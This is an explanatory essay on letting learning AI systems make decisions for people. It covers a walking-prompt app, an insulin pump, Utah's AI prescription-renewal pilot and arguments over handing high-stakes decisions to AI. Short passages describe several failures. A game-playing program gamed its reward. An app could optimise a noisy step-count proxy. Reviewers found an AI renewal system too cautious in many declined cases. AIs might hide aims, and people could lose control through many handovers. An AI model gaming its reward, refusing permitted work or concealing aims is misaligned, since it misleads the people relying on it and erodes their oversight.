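# Letting learning AI systems make decisions for people's benefit: goals, consent and oversight

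## Learning systems that decide for people's benefit

A learning system is an AI system that changes how it makes decisions based on the results of its earlier decisions. Researchers and health services have begun to let such systems choose actions meant to benefit people. *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment* (Xu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) lists trials in which a learning algorithm chose or timed support for people with chronic pain, people trying to lose weight, and people who have trouble keeping up with their medicine. Delegation means giving a system authority to choose and act, within limits, instead of a person. The beneficiary is the person whose welfare the decision should improve. Welfare is how well a person's life goes for them, though philosophers disagree about what that consists of.

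HeartSteps, one of the better documented cases, is a phone app that works with a wristband step counter and suggests short walks. Its makers have run four trials since 2015. The second and third enrolled adults with a new diagnosis of stage 1 hypertension, meaning a systolic blood pressure of 130 to 139 or a diastolic pressure of 80 to 89 (Meng, Dempsey and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluation of the HeartSteps Online Sampling Algorithm*). Five times a day, at moments the user picks in advance, the app either sends a walking suggestion or stays silent. Because this decision is small, it is a good example of how the parts of such a system fit together.

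### The vocabulary

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an algorithm learns how to act from the results of its actions. In *Personalized HeartSteps*, Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019) specify what each of its few basic terms refers to in the second trial.

The *state* is the information available when the algorithm decides: where the user is, how many steps she took in the past half hour and yesterday, the temperature, how much her walking at this time of day has varied over the past week, and how many messages she has had lately. The *action* is to send a suggestion or not. The *reward* is a number that the algorithm receives after each action and tries to make as large as it can over time. In HeartSteps it is the logarithm of the step count over the next 30 minutes. Taking the logarithm keeps one very long walk from outweighing everything else. The *policy*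 is the rule for choosing an action based on the state. Here the rule gives a probability of sending a suggestion, say 70 per cent when the user is at the office in mid-afternoon, and the software then chooses at random with that probability.

People made some of the decisions in advance. For instance, the app sends no suggestion if the sensors indicate that the user might be driving, regardless of what the algorithm has learned.

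The coin allows *exploration*, which means trying an action to learn its effect. An algorithm that always took whichever action looked best so far might never try the other one enough to show that it was better. Liao and colleagues therefore kept the probability of a prompt between 0.1 and 0.8, however strong the evidence became. A *bandit algorithm*, named after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit", is a simple method of this kind. It favours the action with the highest expected immediate reward while still trying others. In the HeartSteps version, the probability of sending a prompt roughly matches the probability, given the data so far, that a prompt will help.

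### One round of learning

This example follows one user at the office in mid-afternoon. Two of its figures come from the first HeartSteps trial. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports an average of 248 steps in the half hour after a decision, and *Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity*, a report on the trial, gives 59 as the average number of steps added by a walking suggestion. Everything else is invented, and the example uses plain step counts, whereas the real algorithm uses logarithms.

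1. The algorithm starts from an estimate that a prompt adds 59 steps for this user, with a standard deviation of 100. On those figures the chance that a prompt helps at all is about 72 per cent, so the probability of sending is 0.72.
2. The coin comes up "send". The user takes 188 steps in the next half hour, 60 fewer than the 248 that the algorithm expected without a prompt.
3. A single half hour proves little, since she may have been stuck in a meeting. Suppose that such counts vary with a standard deviation of 300 for reasons unconnected with the prompt. The standard rule weights each piece of evidence by one over its squared uncertainty, which gives nine parts to the old estimate and one to the new observation: 0.9 × 59 + 0.1 × (−60) ≈ 47 steps. The uncertainty shrinks from 100 to 95.
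4. The next time she is in the same state, the chance that a prompt helps comes out at 69 per cent, and that is the new probability of sending.

So one afternoon's disappointing result changes the policy by three percentage points. The real algorithm ran its calculations once a night, separately for each participant, starting from estimates the team had drawn from the first trial.

A plain bandit optimizes only for the next half hour, when a prompt usually works better than no prompt. But people tire of the messages over time. In the first trial a walking suggestion added 271 steps at the start, and the gain shrank from there. Liao and colleagues therefore expected a pure bandit to send too many prompts. They gave their algorithm a running tally of recent messages, which fades by 5 per cent from one decision to the next, and an estimate of how much each further message would reduce future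 reward. If that reduction were 30 steps in the example, the prompt would have to add more than 30 steps to be worth sending, and the probability would drop from 69 to 57 per cent. The algorithm also had a safeguard against errors in its model of unprompted walking. In simulations built from the first trial's data, it earned more total reward than a plain bandit for 29 of 37 participants.

### Who delegates, who benefits, who answers for harm

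Someone who sets an alarm clock delegates the job of waking her, benefits from it, and is solely responsible if she set it wrong. With a learning system, these roles are often split among different people.

In HeartSteps, the research team does most of the delegating. It chose the algorithm, the reward and the limits on exploration, while the users, who are the beneficiaries, agreed to take part and picked their five times of day. A trial at least gives an injured person somewhere to start in finding out who is responsible. Decentrialz's listing of the current trial, *ADAPT Micro-Randomized Trial*, names the University of Michigan as lead sponsor and the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute as a collaborator. The trial is for 60 heart patients who have just finished a rehabilitation programme or are about to, and it excludes anyone whom a clinical nurse or the investigators judge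 unsafe to take part. If a patient collapsed on a walk that the app suggested, someone could question the sponsor and examine the screening decision.

Outside a trial, it is less clear who is responsible and whose interests the system serves. A health insurer might offer a discount to members who install such an app. If a member slips on ice while walking at the app's prompting, the insurer that delegated the decision, the software company and her doctor (who may never have heard of the app) can each blame one of the others. The insurer may also care more about its claims bill than about her wellbeing. Whoever delegates usually sets the goal, and *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) warns that companies which do not solely pursue the public interest may set the goals of future systems.

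### What sets these systems apart

Pacemakers and thermostats also act for people's benefit, without raising philosophical concerns. A learning system differs because its behaviour keeps changing after someone has approved it. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, contrast two kinds of success. The program that beat champion players at the racing game Gran Turismo learned entirely in simulation, and its developers froze its policy before it raced. In a clinical trial of an app like HeartSteps, the team often has to fix the *learning rule* in advance, but the policy keeps changing during the trial, differently for each person.

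Early pilot data from HeartSteps illustrate this with two participants who had the same approved software. For one, the estimated effect of a prompt fell below zero, yet the probability of sending one stayed between 0.2 and 0.4, which Liao and colleagues judged "likely too much". The other responded strongly at first and began to tire of the prompts around 10 July, but the algorithm did not really start to reduce them until 16 July. The team found these faults by examining the algorithm's decisions for individual participants, and began revising it.

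When a learning system tries a bad action, the person it is meant to help bears the consequences, whereas a checkers program that tries a bad move only loses a game. Gazi and colleagues note that algorithms with good long-run guarantees may still perform very poorly early on, when data are scarce. HeartSteps sets a minimum probability of 0.1 for sending a prompt. With five decisions a day for 90 days, or 450 in all, a user who was always available would get about 45 prompts on average even if prompts did nothing for her. The minimum is there partly because she might change, and partly because the random choices give researchers data for designing the next version, so she bears some of the burden for later users. Few would object to this with walking prompts, but it would be harder to justify with drug doses.

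Choosing the goal is another difficulty. Everyone agrees on what counts as winning at checkers, but reasonable people disagree about whether a woman who walks more and hates it is better off. Someone must settle on an answer and express it as a number before a learning system can start. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that happiness, good judgment and autonomy are all hard to define and measure, and that systems will optimise what is measurable.

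### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A proxy is something measurable that stands in for what people want. HeartSteps uses a chain of proxies. The user presumably wants a longer and healthier life. Lower blood pressure stands in for that, regular activity for lower blood pressure, steps in a given half hour for regular activity, and the wristband's count for the steps actually taken.

Any of these links can fail under pressure. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, describes the general problem. Hendrycks and colleagues give its usual form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Their examples include a program that earned a high score in a boat-racing game by going the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats, without finishing the race.

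The failure can be less spectacular in a walking app. Liao and colleagues mention that the wristband's step data are noisy, partly because of incidental hand movements. Suppose a mid-afternoon prompt gets our user to take 60 extra steps, all of them real. After dinner the same prompt gets her up to wash the dishes, and the band records 90 extra steps, none of them real. Such errors hardly mattered when no one was using the count to make choices, because people with higher counts did, on the whole, walk more. But an algorithm that has to ration its messages will save them for the evening, because 90 is more than 60. Her recorded gain per prompt then rises by half, while her actual gain falls to zero. Choosing the action with the highest count also means choosing, to some extent, the action with the largest error in the count, and the harder the algorithm optimises, the more of the apparent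 gain may be error.

Counting steps accurately would not solve this problem. She might walk at three o'clock instead of five, which would increase her steps in the rewarded half hour but not over the whole day. Or the extra walking may be real but too slight to matter. Five prompts a day at 59 steps each add about 300 steps. In *The effect of a pedometer-based community walking intervention*, a 12-week trial with 79 people in its step-count analysis, a walking programme raised daily steps by about 3,000 more than in the control group. Neither number is enough to infer a change in blood pressure, but an app could clearly keep improving its reward for months without improving its users' health.

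Among the app's first eight pilot participants, the average step count after a decision time was 125 steps higher than in the week before the prompts began, and it rose for seven of the eight. This is encouraging about step counts, but the comparison was small, had no control group, and did not test the rest of the chain.

The HeartSteps researchers have since changed the algorithm's goal. Gao, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing Causality in Reinforcement Learning With Bagged Decision Times*, design an algorithm for the app's next version whose reward is the user's daily "commitment to being active", and treat the 30-minute step count as one link in the chain leading to it. Commitment is probably closer to what matters for lasting health, but a wristband can't record it, so the app has to ask users about it. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning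 With Delayed Negative Effects*, point out that frequent surveys burden people and may make them engage less, so their algorithm also decides each day whether a survey is worthwhile. On days without one, the algorithm has only indirect signs of commitment, and in the model of HeartSteps in *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters* (2026), a day's passive signal is not enough to recover the true reward. Commitment is also only a proxy for health, since someone can be committed to being active and still have a badly damaged knee.

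### Wiener's warning

Decades before today's learning systems, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned about giving machines the wrong goal. He did so in a December 1959 lecture, which *Science* published in adapted form the following spring as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He had in mind machines that played checkers and, after 10 to 20 hours of learning, beat the people who had programmed them. He wrote that if we use a machine that we cannot effectively interfere with once it has started, we need to be certain beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one we actually want. In one of his examples, a factory programmed for maximum productivity makes so many unsalable bottles that its owner goes bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

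Wiener argued that being able to stop a machine is no use to people who lack the information to know when they should. He compared them to a patient whose muscles work perfectly but who falls over because he gets no sensation from his limbs. His main concern was speed, and a walking app seems safe enough in that respect, because it makes five decisions a day and updates overnight, which leaves people plenty of time to step in. But a team that watches only step counts is in something like the patient's position, because the counts look the same whether the app is working or has drifted away from promoting health.

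Anyone delegating a decision of this kind has to make a series of choices, and the earlier ones constrain the later ones. They must first decide what to delegate and how far, for example whether the app may only time a message or may also set exercise targets. They must then decide what counts as welfare, and whose welfare counts. Next, they must turn that idea into a goal the system can pursue. They can write a reward by hand, rely on users' approval or written principles, or let the system revise the goal as it goes. This last option matters more with proposals for agents that learn mainly from their own experience. After that, they must obtain consent and authority, test the system on past records and in trials, and, once it is running, remain able to monitor it, overrule it and switch it off.

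## Deciding what to hand over, and how far

When to send a walking prompt is an easy decision to delegate. A badly timed prompt annoys the user only for a moment, she can ignore it, and the system gets a step count half an hour later. Most decisions that people might hand to a learning system are harder in some way. It helps to ask five questions about each: how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, how soon and how clearly the results would show, whether the system decides better than the people it would replace, and whether the beneficiary wants to decide for herself.

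The severity of a mistake is often a poor guide to how easily it can be reversed. A slightly inferior pension plan does little damage in any one year, but if the choice is binding, the damage lasts for life. A month on the wrong blood pressure tablet may feel worse, but the doctor can switch the patient back. Reversibility matters more than usual with learning systems because they experiment on the people they serve, who have to live with the results.

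A system also needs to see the results of its decisions to learn from them. One that advised teenagers on careers would wait decades to find out how its advice had worked, and even then nobody would know how a different career would have gone. In the meantime, it would learn from whatever feedback came quickly, such as whether the teenager liked the advice.

An AI system should be compared with the people who make the decision now. A system that performs worse than a good specialist may still do better than an exhausted junior doctor, or than no doctor at all.

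Finally, some people would rather make a decision themselves, even if they decide a little less well. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) defines welfare so that how much a person gains from a choice depends partly on whether she made it freely. By that definition, a system could pick the better option for her and still leave her worse off.

A poor answer to one of these questions need not rule out delegation. Errors in insulin dosing can be severe, for example, but the feedback is very good.

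### When a biased expert is worth using

Economists have a simple model of when to let someone better informed decide. Bengt Holmström began this line of work in the 1970s, and Wouter Dessein extended it in 2002. Suppose a woman with diabetes has to choose an insulin dose at dinner. She knows that she needs 20 units on average, but the right dose varies from evening to evening with a variance of 9 (a standard deviation of 3 units). A pump with a glucose sensor can work out the right dose exactly, but it has a bias, b, and always gives b units more than she needs. The model measures harm by the square of the error, so a dose off by 4 units is four times as bad as one off by 2.

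If she decides, her best choice is 20 units every evening, and her average loss equals the variance, 9. If the pump decides, the loss is b² every evening, so she should delegate when b² is less than 9. With b = 2 the pump's loss is 4, and she should let it decide. With b = 4 the loss is 16, and she does better choosing 20 units herself, even though the pump has far better information.

She could also ask the pump for a recommendation and then decide. Dessein argued that a biased adviser slants its advice, the listener discounts it, and useful information is lost, so when the bias is small it's better to delegate the decision outright. This applies to software only if its training rewarded it for getting its recommendations accepted. Otherwise she can take the recommendation and subtract the bias.

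Holmström's own interest was in limiting what the delegate may choose, and here the arithmetic is more encouraging. Suppose the right dose is equally likely to fall anywhere between 14.8 and 25.2 units, which gives the same variance of 9. She lets the pump with b = 4 choose freely, but never more than 21.2 units. On evenings when she needs less than 17.2 units, the pump still overshoots by 4. On all the others it hits the cap, and 21.2 is exactly the average of what she needs on those evenings. Her average loss is now about 7.8, compared with 16 if the pump has a free hand and 9 if she decides alone. So a system too biased to trust with the whole decision may still be worth using within limits. (The pump with b = 2 also improves with a cap, from 4 to about 3.)

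The model assumes that she knows b and that it stays constant, but neither assumption is safe with a learning system. If she is unsure of the bias, the expected loss is the square of its average plus its variance. A pump whose bias averages 2, with a standard deviation of 2.5, has an expected loss of 4 + 6.25 = 10.25, so she should keep the decision. The bias can also grow if the system is learning from a faulty proxy, like the earlier walking app that mistook washing-up for exercise. If the bias starts at 2 and grows by a quarter of a unit each month, the system looks excellent at launch but passes 3 after four months, and by an annual review it has been doing net harm for eight months. Learning can also shrink a bias if the reward tracks welfare closely enough.

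Decisions are often delegated through a chain of several parties. Perrier defines the cost of delegation as the gap between the delegate's objective and the welfare of the person it acts for. In a chain, the relevant gap is the last delegate's, which is the sum of the shifts that each link adds to the previous objective. If a clinic's aims would raise the dose by 1 unit, the software company's by another 1, and the training process by a further 1.5, the patient faces a total bias of 3.5. This exceeds her limit of 3, even though each shift is below it.

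The model makes delegation look better than it should in this example, for two reasons. First, squared loss is the same for an overdose and an underdose of equal size, but 4 units too many could leave her unconscious overnight, while 4 too few would probably mean a bad reading in the morning, so she should tolerate less upward bias than the formula allows. Second, the model leaves out the value of deciding for oneself. One could add a penalty v for losing the decision and delegate when b² + v is less than 9. With b = 2, she should keep the decision if v is above 5.

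### Degrees of delegation

The cap is one way to delegate part of a decision. Another is to vary when a person can step in. The table shows five degrees of delegation, using the example of a patient who asks to renew a prescription.

| Degree | What the system does | If the doctor is busy and does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Shows the doctor a recommendation | No renewal |
| Action after approval | Prepares the renewal and waits for a signature | No renewal |
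| Action with a veto | Announces the renewal and sends it a day later | The renewal goes out |
| Action with later review | Sends the renewal at once and files the case for a doctor to read | The renewal has gone out, and any mistake stands |
| Action alone | Sends the renewal at once, with no check of the individual case | The renewal has gone out |

The largest step is from approval to veto, because from veto onward an action goes ahead even if the doctor isn't paying attention. Approval can also weaken without any change in the rules, if a doctor with a long queue starts approving actions without checking them.

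A system can automate some tasks more than others. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, note that automation researchers have long treated which functions a machine takes over and how far it automates each one as separate questions. An app might time reminders on its own, ask for approval before changing an exercise target and, for medicines, only give advice.

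### An insulin pump that sets its own doses

Beta Bionics, an American company, makes the iLet, an insulin pump for people with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies produce little or no insulin. These patients ordinarily estimate the carbohydrate in each meal and work out their own doses, every day for life. The iLet takes over most of that work. It gets a glucose reading from a sensor every five minutes, decides how much insulin to give, and adjusts its dosing based on the effects of earlier doses. It makes 288 of these decisions a day, so nobody could approve each one.

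The user starts the insulin pump by entering her body weight. After that, she can announce a meal and indicate whether it has her usual amount of carbohydrate, more, or less. She can also move the glucose target slightly up or down. Neither she nor her doctor can set the background rate of insulin or the dose per gram of carbohydrate, or order an extra dose to correct a high reading. She can always take the pump off and go back to injections.

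*Efficacy and Safety of iLet Bionic Pancreas*, a review, covers four randomised trials in adults aged 18 to 79 and children aged 6 to 17. Each trial lasted 13 weeks and had between 90 and 324 participants, and most compared the iLet with the participants' usual insulin delivery. The main measure, a blood test called HbA1c that reflects average blood sugar over the previous two or three months, fell by about 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points with the iLet. Participants also spent more of the day in the target range, with minimal increases in dangerously low blood sugar or other adverse events. A Dutch conference report, *Review wetenschappelijk congres American Diabetes Association*, describes 90 people who spent 13 weeks on usual care and then 13 weeks on the iLet. Their HbA1c improved without more episodes of low blood sugar, but this before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than the randomised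 ones. Beta Bionics supplied the devices and part of the funding.

These results are good evidence that the system decides better than the people it replaces, because those people were in the trials. But the trials lasted only thirteen weeks, which is barely long enough for the change to show up in HbA1c. That is much too short to show whether users keep their eyesight and kidney function, the outcomes that make HbA1c worth measuring, or how the dosing would develop over years of adaptation.

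The pump's results on the other tests are mixed. Too much insulin can kill, and no one can take a dose back out. But a bad trend shows up within minutes in clear numerical readings, the algorithm can stop the flow, and the user can eat sugar. Being spared the calculations is most of the appeal for many people, but the missing controls may be a real loss to someone who has managed her own doses well for twenty years. Limiting her control protects her only as long as she goes along with it, because she could get more insulin by announcing a meal she isn't eating, and the algorithm would then be adapting to false reports.

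### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is piloting AI for a slower decision, whether to renew a prescription. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes the state's January 2026 announcement that an AI system from the company Doctronic would renew prescriptions for residents who ask. Prescribing normally requires a licence, but the state agreed not to enforce its professional conduct rules against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to a contract.

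That contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), sets narrow limits. The system may renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it, but it may not start a new drug or change a dose. The patient proves her identity and photographs the label, and the system checks a national prescription database. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in her health. If anything falls outside the guidelines, the case goes to a doctor, and the patient or the pharmacist can also send it there.

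The list has about 190 drugs, including birth control and common treatments for blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and depression. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* says that the program excludes controlled substances, injectables and short courses of antibiotics. But the list includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the heart-rhythm drug flecainide. A careless renewal of these drugs can do serious harm, and so can a gap in treatment, because a patient who runs out of a blood thinner may have a stroke. Refusing a renewal is therefore not automatically safe, and the office that designs such a system has to decide how to weigh one error against the other.

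The agreement relaxes review in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor checks every decision before the renewal goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, the renewal goes out at once and a doctor reviews every decision afterwards.
3. From then on, doctors review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month.

The system first acts only after approval, then acts with later review, and finally, for most patients, acts alone. The agreement defines these phases by numbers of patients and lists benchmarks, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark for them. The numbers are also small for detecting dangerous renewals. If doctors found none among the first 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2 per cent, by the usual statistical rule of thumb. Suppose that in the third phase the system handles 1,000 renewals a month and five are dangerous.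 A 5 per cent sample would include at least one of the five only about 23 per cent of the time, and a 10 per cent sample about 41 per cent.

In August 2026 the pilot was still in its first phase, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, which reports the results of the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and in 97 per cent of cases at least one of the two approved. Reviewers thought the AI had been too cautious in 31 per cent of the cases it declined to renew. The article describes the second phase as a check of 10 per cent of cases, which would be much looser than the arrangement in the agreement.

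At these rates, the AI would recommend renewal for 720 of every 1,000 requests. The first doctor would question about 65 of those renewals, and about 22 would have no doctor's support. About 87 other patients would be referred unnecessarily. The 97 per cent figure is flattering, because a second opinion was sought only after an objection, which could raise the approval rate but not lower it. The reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information the AI had collected, so they might never learn of something the AI failed to ask about. But doctors also disagree among themselves. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides shown to the state's medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other, and that the disagreements mostly carried mild risks. The state has removed one drug from the list and begun an independent evaluation.

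None of this yet shows whether patients are better off. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents. It also reported no robust evidence of benefit, because the office had left most measures of benefit for later phases.

The medical profession's main objection, made by the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), is that every refill calls for a fresh clinical judgement, and that patients who go without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. According to Doctronic's proposal, however,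 clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, in a state where all but five counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas. If Doctronic is right, the AI's questions about side effects are an improvement on what many patients get now, but if the board is right about what doctors do with a refill request, the pilot removes a useful check. Agreement rates can't settle this, but comparing the pilot's patients with similar patients under ordinary care would help.

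One of the state's responses was to look at what information the system has. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether Doctronic should need access to a patient's existing health record before renewing anything, and the slides for the medical board list better use of health records among the improvements to the pilot. In the economists' model, the case for delegating depends on the delegate knowing more than the person it replaces. Without the record, the AI may know less than the patient's own doctor, and would then have no such advantage to offset its errors.

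The bias may also change. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where doctors found it too cautious. That may well be right for those patients, but the tuned system differs slightly from the one doctors checked on the first patients, and adjustments for excess caution only move it towards approving more.

Utah has meanwhile widened its trials of medical AI. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, lists pilots by three more companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and the slides mention about 40 new proposals. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the refill programme was a doctor, and that the head of the medical board had learned of the programme from the news. The state has since set up a working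 group with the board.

### What people say they want to delegate

Surveys help answer the fifth question, whether people want to make a decision themselves. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults how much of a task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. The survey covered 45 tasks in nine areas of life, and each person rated one task from each area on a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (all).

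Travel had the highest average, at 2.40, followed by communication at 2.37. Physical health averaged 1.95, and mental health and emotional support had the lowest average, at 1.51. Nearly a third of the answers about mental health were "none". People disagreed about personal finance. In 17 per cent of answers they wanted the AI to do everything, and in 19 per cent they wanted it to do nothing, so a single default would suit many of them badly. Across all areas, people chose full delegation in 15 per cent of answers.

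Trust in the AI predicted these answers better than anything else Wheeler and colleagues measured. Each extra point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with 0.47 points more delegation, while each extra point of worry that life would become less fulfilling was associated with only 0.08 points less. This suggests that doubts about competence hold people back more than a wish to keep the decision for themselves, in which case people may hand over much more as the systems improve. But these are correlations, and people who already want to delegate something may persuade themselves to trust the system. The sample was also favourable to AI, since everyone in it had used AI before and 62 per cent had a positive view of it.

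Wheeler and colleagues also asked people how they would want the AI to work, and stress that many wanted to keep a say. About 66 per cent of the usable answers described help or collaboration, and 48 per cent described the AI carrying out the task itself; some described both. Only 9 per cent explicitly asked to review, approve or override what it did. People who want such a check may not think to mention it, but the figure doesn't suggest strong demand for one.

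People who have delegated work complain about different things. Ma and colleagues analysed 73,093 Reddit posts by users of OpenClaw, an AI agent that runs on the user's computer and can edit files and send messages for them. They used a language model to label which value each post was about and whether the agent had met it. The agent had met the value in 68 per cent of posts about how well it did its task, 35 per cent of posts about the money and effort it took, and 11 per cent of posts about exposure to risk. Reddit users who post about an agent are hardly typical, and people tend to write about risk when something has gone wrong. Even so, users seem to have been fairly happy with the work and much less happy with supervising it. A survey that asks only which tasks people would hand over will miss this.

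### The case for a wide handover

So far, this section has considered delegating decisions one at a time. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that people should eventually hand over most high-stakes decisions, including moral and political ones. AIs could become far more intelligent than people, and also more conscientious, because their makers can aim for good character, which evolution did not do with humans. They could also keep up with events that move too fast for human deliberation. Past societies made terrible moral errors without noticing, and ours is probably making some too. AIs that only gave advice would not be enough, because people often ignore moral advice they find strange or demanding. The blogger compares giving people a veto to letting a novice overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen.

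Under the proposal, any such handover should wait until there is strong evidence that the AIs are not hiding other aims. The AIs should also have stable preferences, remain willing to revise their values, and have done well with lower-stakes decisions such as running a company. An early handover should be reversible.

In the economists' model, this argument is mostly about variance, because the more an AI knows that people don't, the more they lose by deciding for themselves. That is correct and already applies to many ordinary decisions, but the AI's bias also matters and is hard to estimate. We know that Carlsen is better than a novice because chess games have quick, clear results, which we wouldn't get when an AI decides how much the suffering of wild animals should count. Good results in running a company would be little evidence about the AI's bias on a question like that. Bentham's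 Bulldog accepts that ethics is harder to verify than other fields, and proposes asking professional philosophers whether the AIs reason better than the best people. This would test the quality of the arguments, but an AI with slightly wrong aims could still argue very well.

In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka objects to handing some decisions to machines, even machines with a perfect record. When a judge sentences someone to life in prison, or a doctor decides on a patient's treatment, she thinks the person is owed a decision by someone who understands what it means for that particular life and takes responsibility for it. A machine can reach the same verdict, but it can't understand or take responsibility for it in this way. She concludes that people should have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and that the public should decide which ones. She doesn't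 think it is enough for a person to sign off on the machine's output, because such people tend to go along with it and may end up mainly as someone to blame.

The Utah agreement contains a small example of what worries Susienka. A human prescriber's name can appear on a renewal, and the state has promised not to discipline that prescriber for relying on the AI, provided the prescriber has no direct contact with the patient. An injured patient can still sue the company, but Susienka's concern is that the named doctor has not considered the patient's case.

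Susienka's argument is weaker where she objects that an AI judges people by statistics about others like them. Doctors routinely rely on such statistics, and the iLet adjusts its doses to each user's own readings. Her argument also depends on the human decision-maker giving people real recognition. A doctor who signs forty renewals between appointments gives none of those patients much, and many patients would accept a faceless decision about a cholesterol tablet to avoid a two-week wait. The argument is much stronger for prison sentences than for refills, and Susienka limits it to high-stakes decisions in relationships that already carry duties. Within those limits, it gives a reason to leave some decisions to people even when the system makes fewer mistakes, but she doesn't say how many extra mistakes that would justify.

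She also argues that citizens who stop making hard judgements may lose both the ability to make them and the sense that they are responsible for the result. This leads to the worry about disempowerment, that people could lose control of their institutions through many separate handovers, each of them sensible. Bentham's Bulldog replies that voters already hand power to representatives, and that people could keep control of the solar system while AIs managed resources further away. There may also one day be vastly more digital minds than humans, and a future run by humans might neglect them. That last point matters only if such minds can have welfare, which is disputed.

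The comparison with representatives leaves out how voters keep control of them. Voters can remove a government, and governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and obey orders. An AI that did most of the work and made most of the decisions would depend on people for much less. A legal right to take the decisions back, which Bentham's Bulldog recommends, would then help only to the extent that people could tell when to use it and run things themselves afterwards. Someone who stops using the iLet can go back to injections because she, or her doctor, still knows how to work out a dose.

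## Choosing what counts as welfare, and whose

An insulin pump's goal is unusually easy to choose, because almost everyone with diabetes wants to avoid dangerous blood sugar. People disagree much more about most other goals a learning system might pursue. For example, whether a woman who walks more but hates it is better off depends on what welfare is.

Philosophers start by separating what is good in itself from what is good only as a means. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) gives wealth as an example of a means, and proxies such as step counts are means too. People choosing a proxy need some idea of the end it serves, or they can't tell whether the proxy is a good one.

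### Three accounts of welfare

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit sorted theories of welfare into three families: hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* proposes a broader classification, but Parfit's is still the standard one.

Hedonists think a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Jeremy Bentham measured a pleasure mainly by its duration and intensity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* uses an oyster to illustrate an odd result of this view. Suppose a human life of 80 years contains 100 units of pleasure a year, or 8,000 in all, and a barely conscious oyster gets a hundredth of a unit a year. An oyster that lived more than 800,000 years would then have the better life. John Stuart Mill replied that some pleasures are of higher quality than others, whatever their amount. Critics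 answer that if reading Shakespeare is better because it is nobler, then something besides pleasure makes a life go well.

Robert Nozick's experience machine is a more serious problem for hedonism. The machine would give you any experiences you liked, such as writing a great novel, and you would never know that they weren't real. Many people would refuse to plug in for life, apparently because they want to do things and not merely feel as if they had. Hedonists can reply that this intuition helps people get more pleasure, since those who chase pleasure directly tend to get less of it than those who care about things like writing novels. That may explain why we have the intuition, but it doesn't show that it is wrong.

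Desire theories hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. They can explain what is wrong with life on the machine, since she wants to write the novel and on the machine she doesn't write it. But people can want things that are terrible for them. The encyclopedia describes a boy so angry with his mother that he wants to shoot himself, though he would clearly be better off putting the gun down. Desire theorists therefore count desires over a whole life. Parfit imagined a free, harmless drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving every morning, which the addict can always satisfy. Adding up satisfied desires makes this addiction look like a benefit, so theorists give priority to desires about one's life as a whole. Even those can rest on ignorance, as when a monk who has lived in a monastery since early childhood turns down a life outside that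 he can't picture.

Desire theories of welfare usually count only the desires a person would have if she knew all the relevant facts. But a brilliant mathematician who knows her options perfectly well might still want above all to count blades of grass. Some philosophers accept that counting grass is then the best life for her, and others take the case as proof that the theory is false. Critics also object that the theory makes things good because we want them, when we usually want something because we think it is good.

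Objective list theorists name several things that are good for people, such as health, knowledge, friendship and autonomy. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) apply this kind of approach to AI in *Positive Alignment*. They want systems to support human flourishing, which they say covers health, life satisfaction, purpose, character and close relationships. The standard objection is that such lists are elitist, because they imply that something can be good for a person who neither wants nor enjoys it. Some theorists respond with a hybrid view, on which friendship benefits people only if they also enjoy or want it. Others point out that believing in a list doesn't commit anyone to imposing it. Someone can think that a man would be better off with more friends and also that he should decide how to spend his evenings.

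### Two plans for one person

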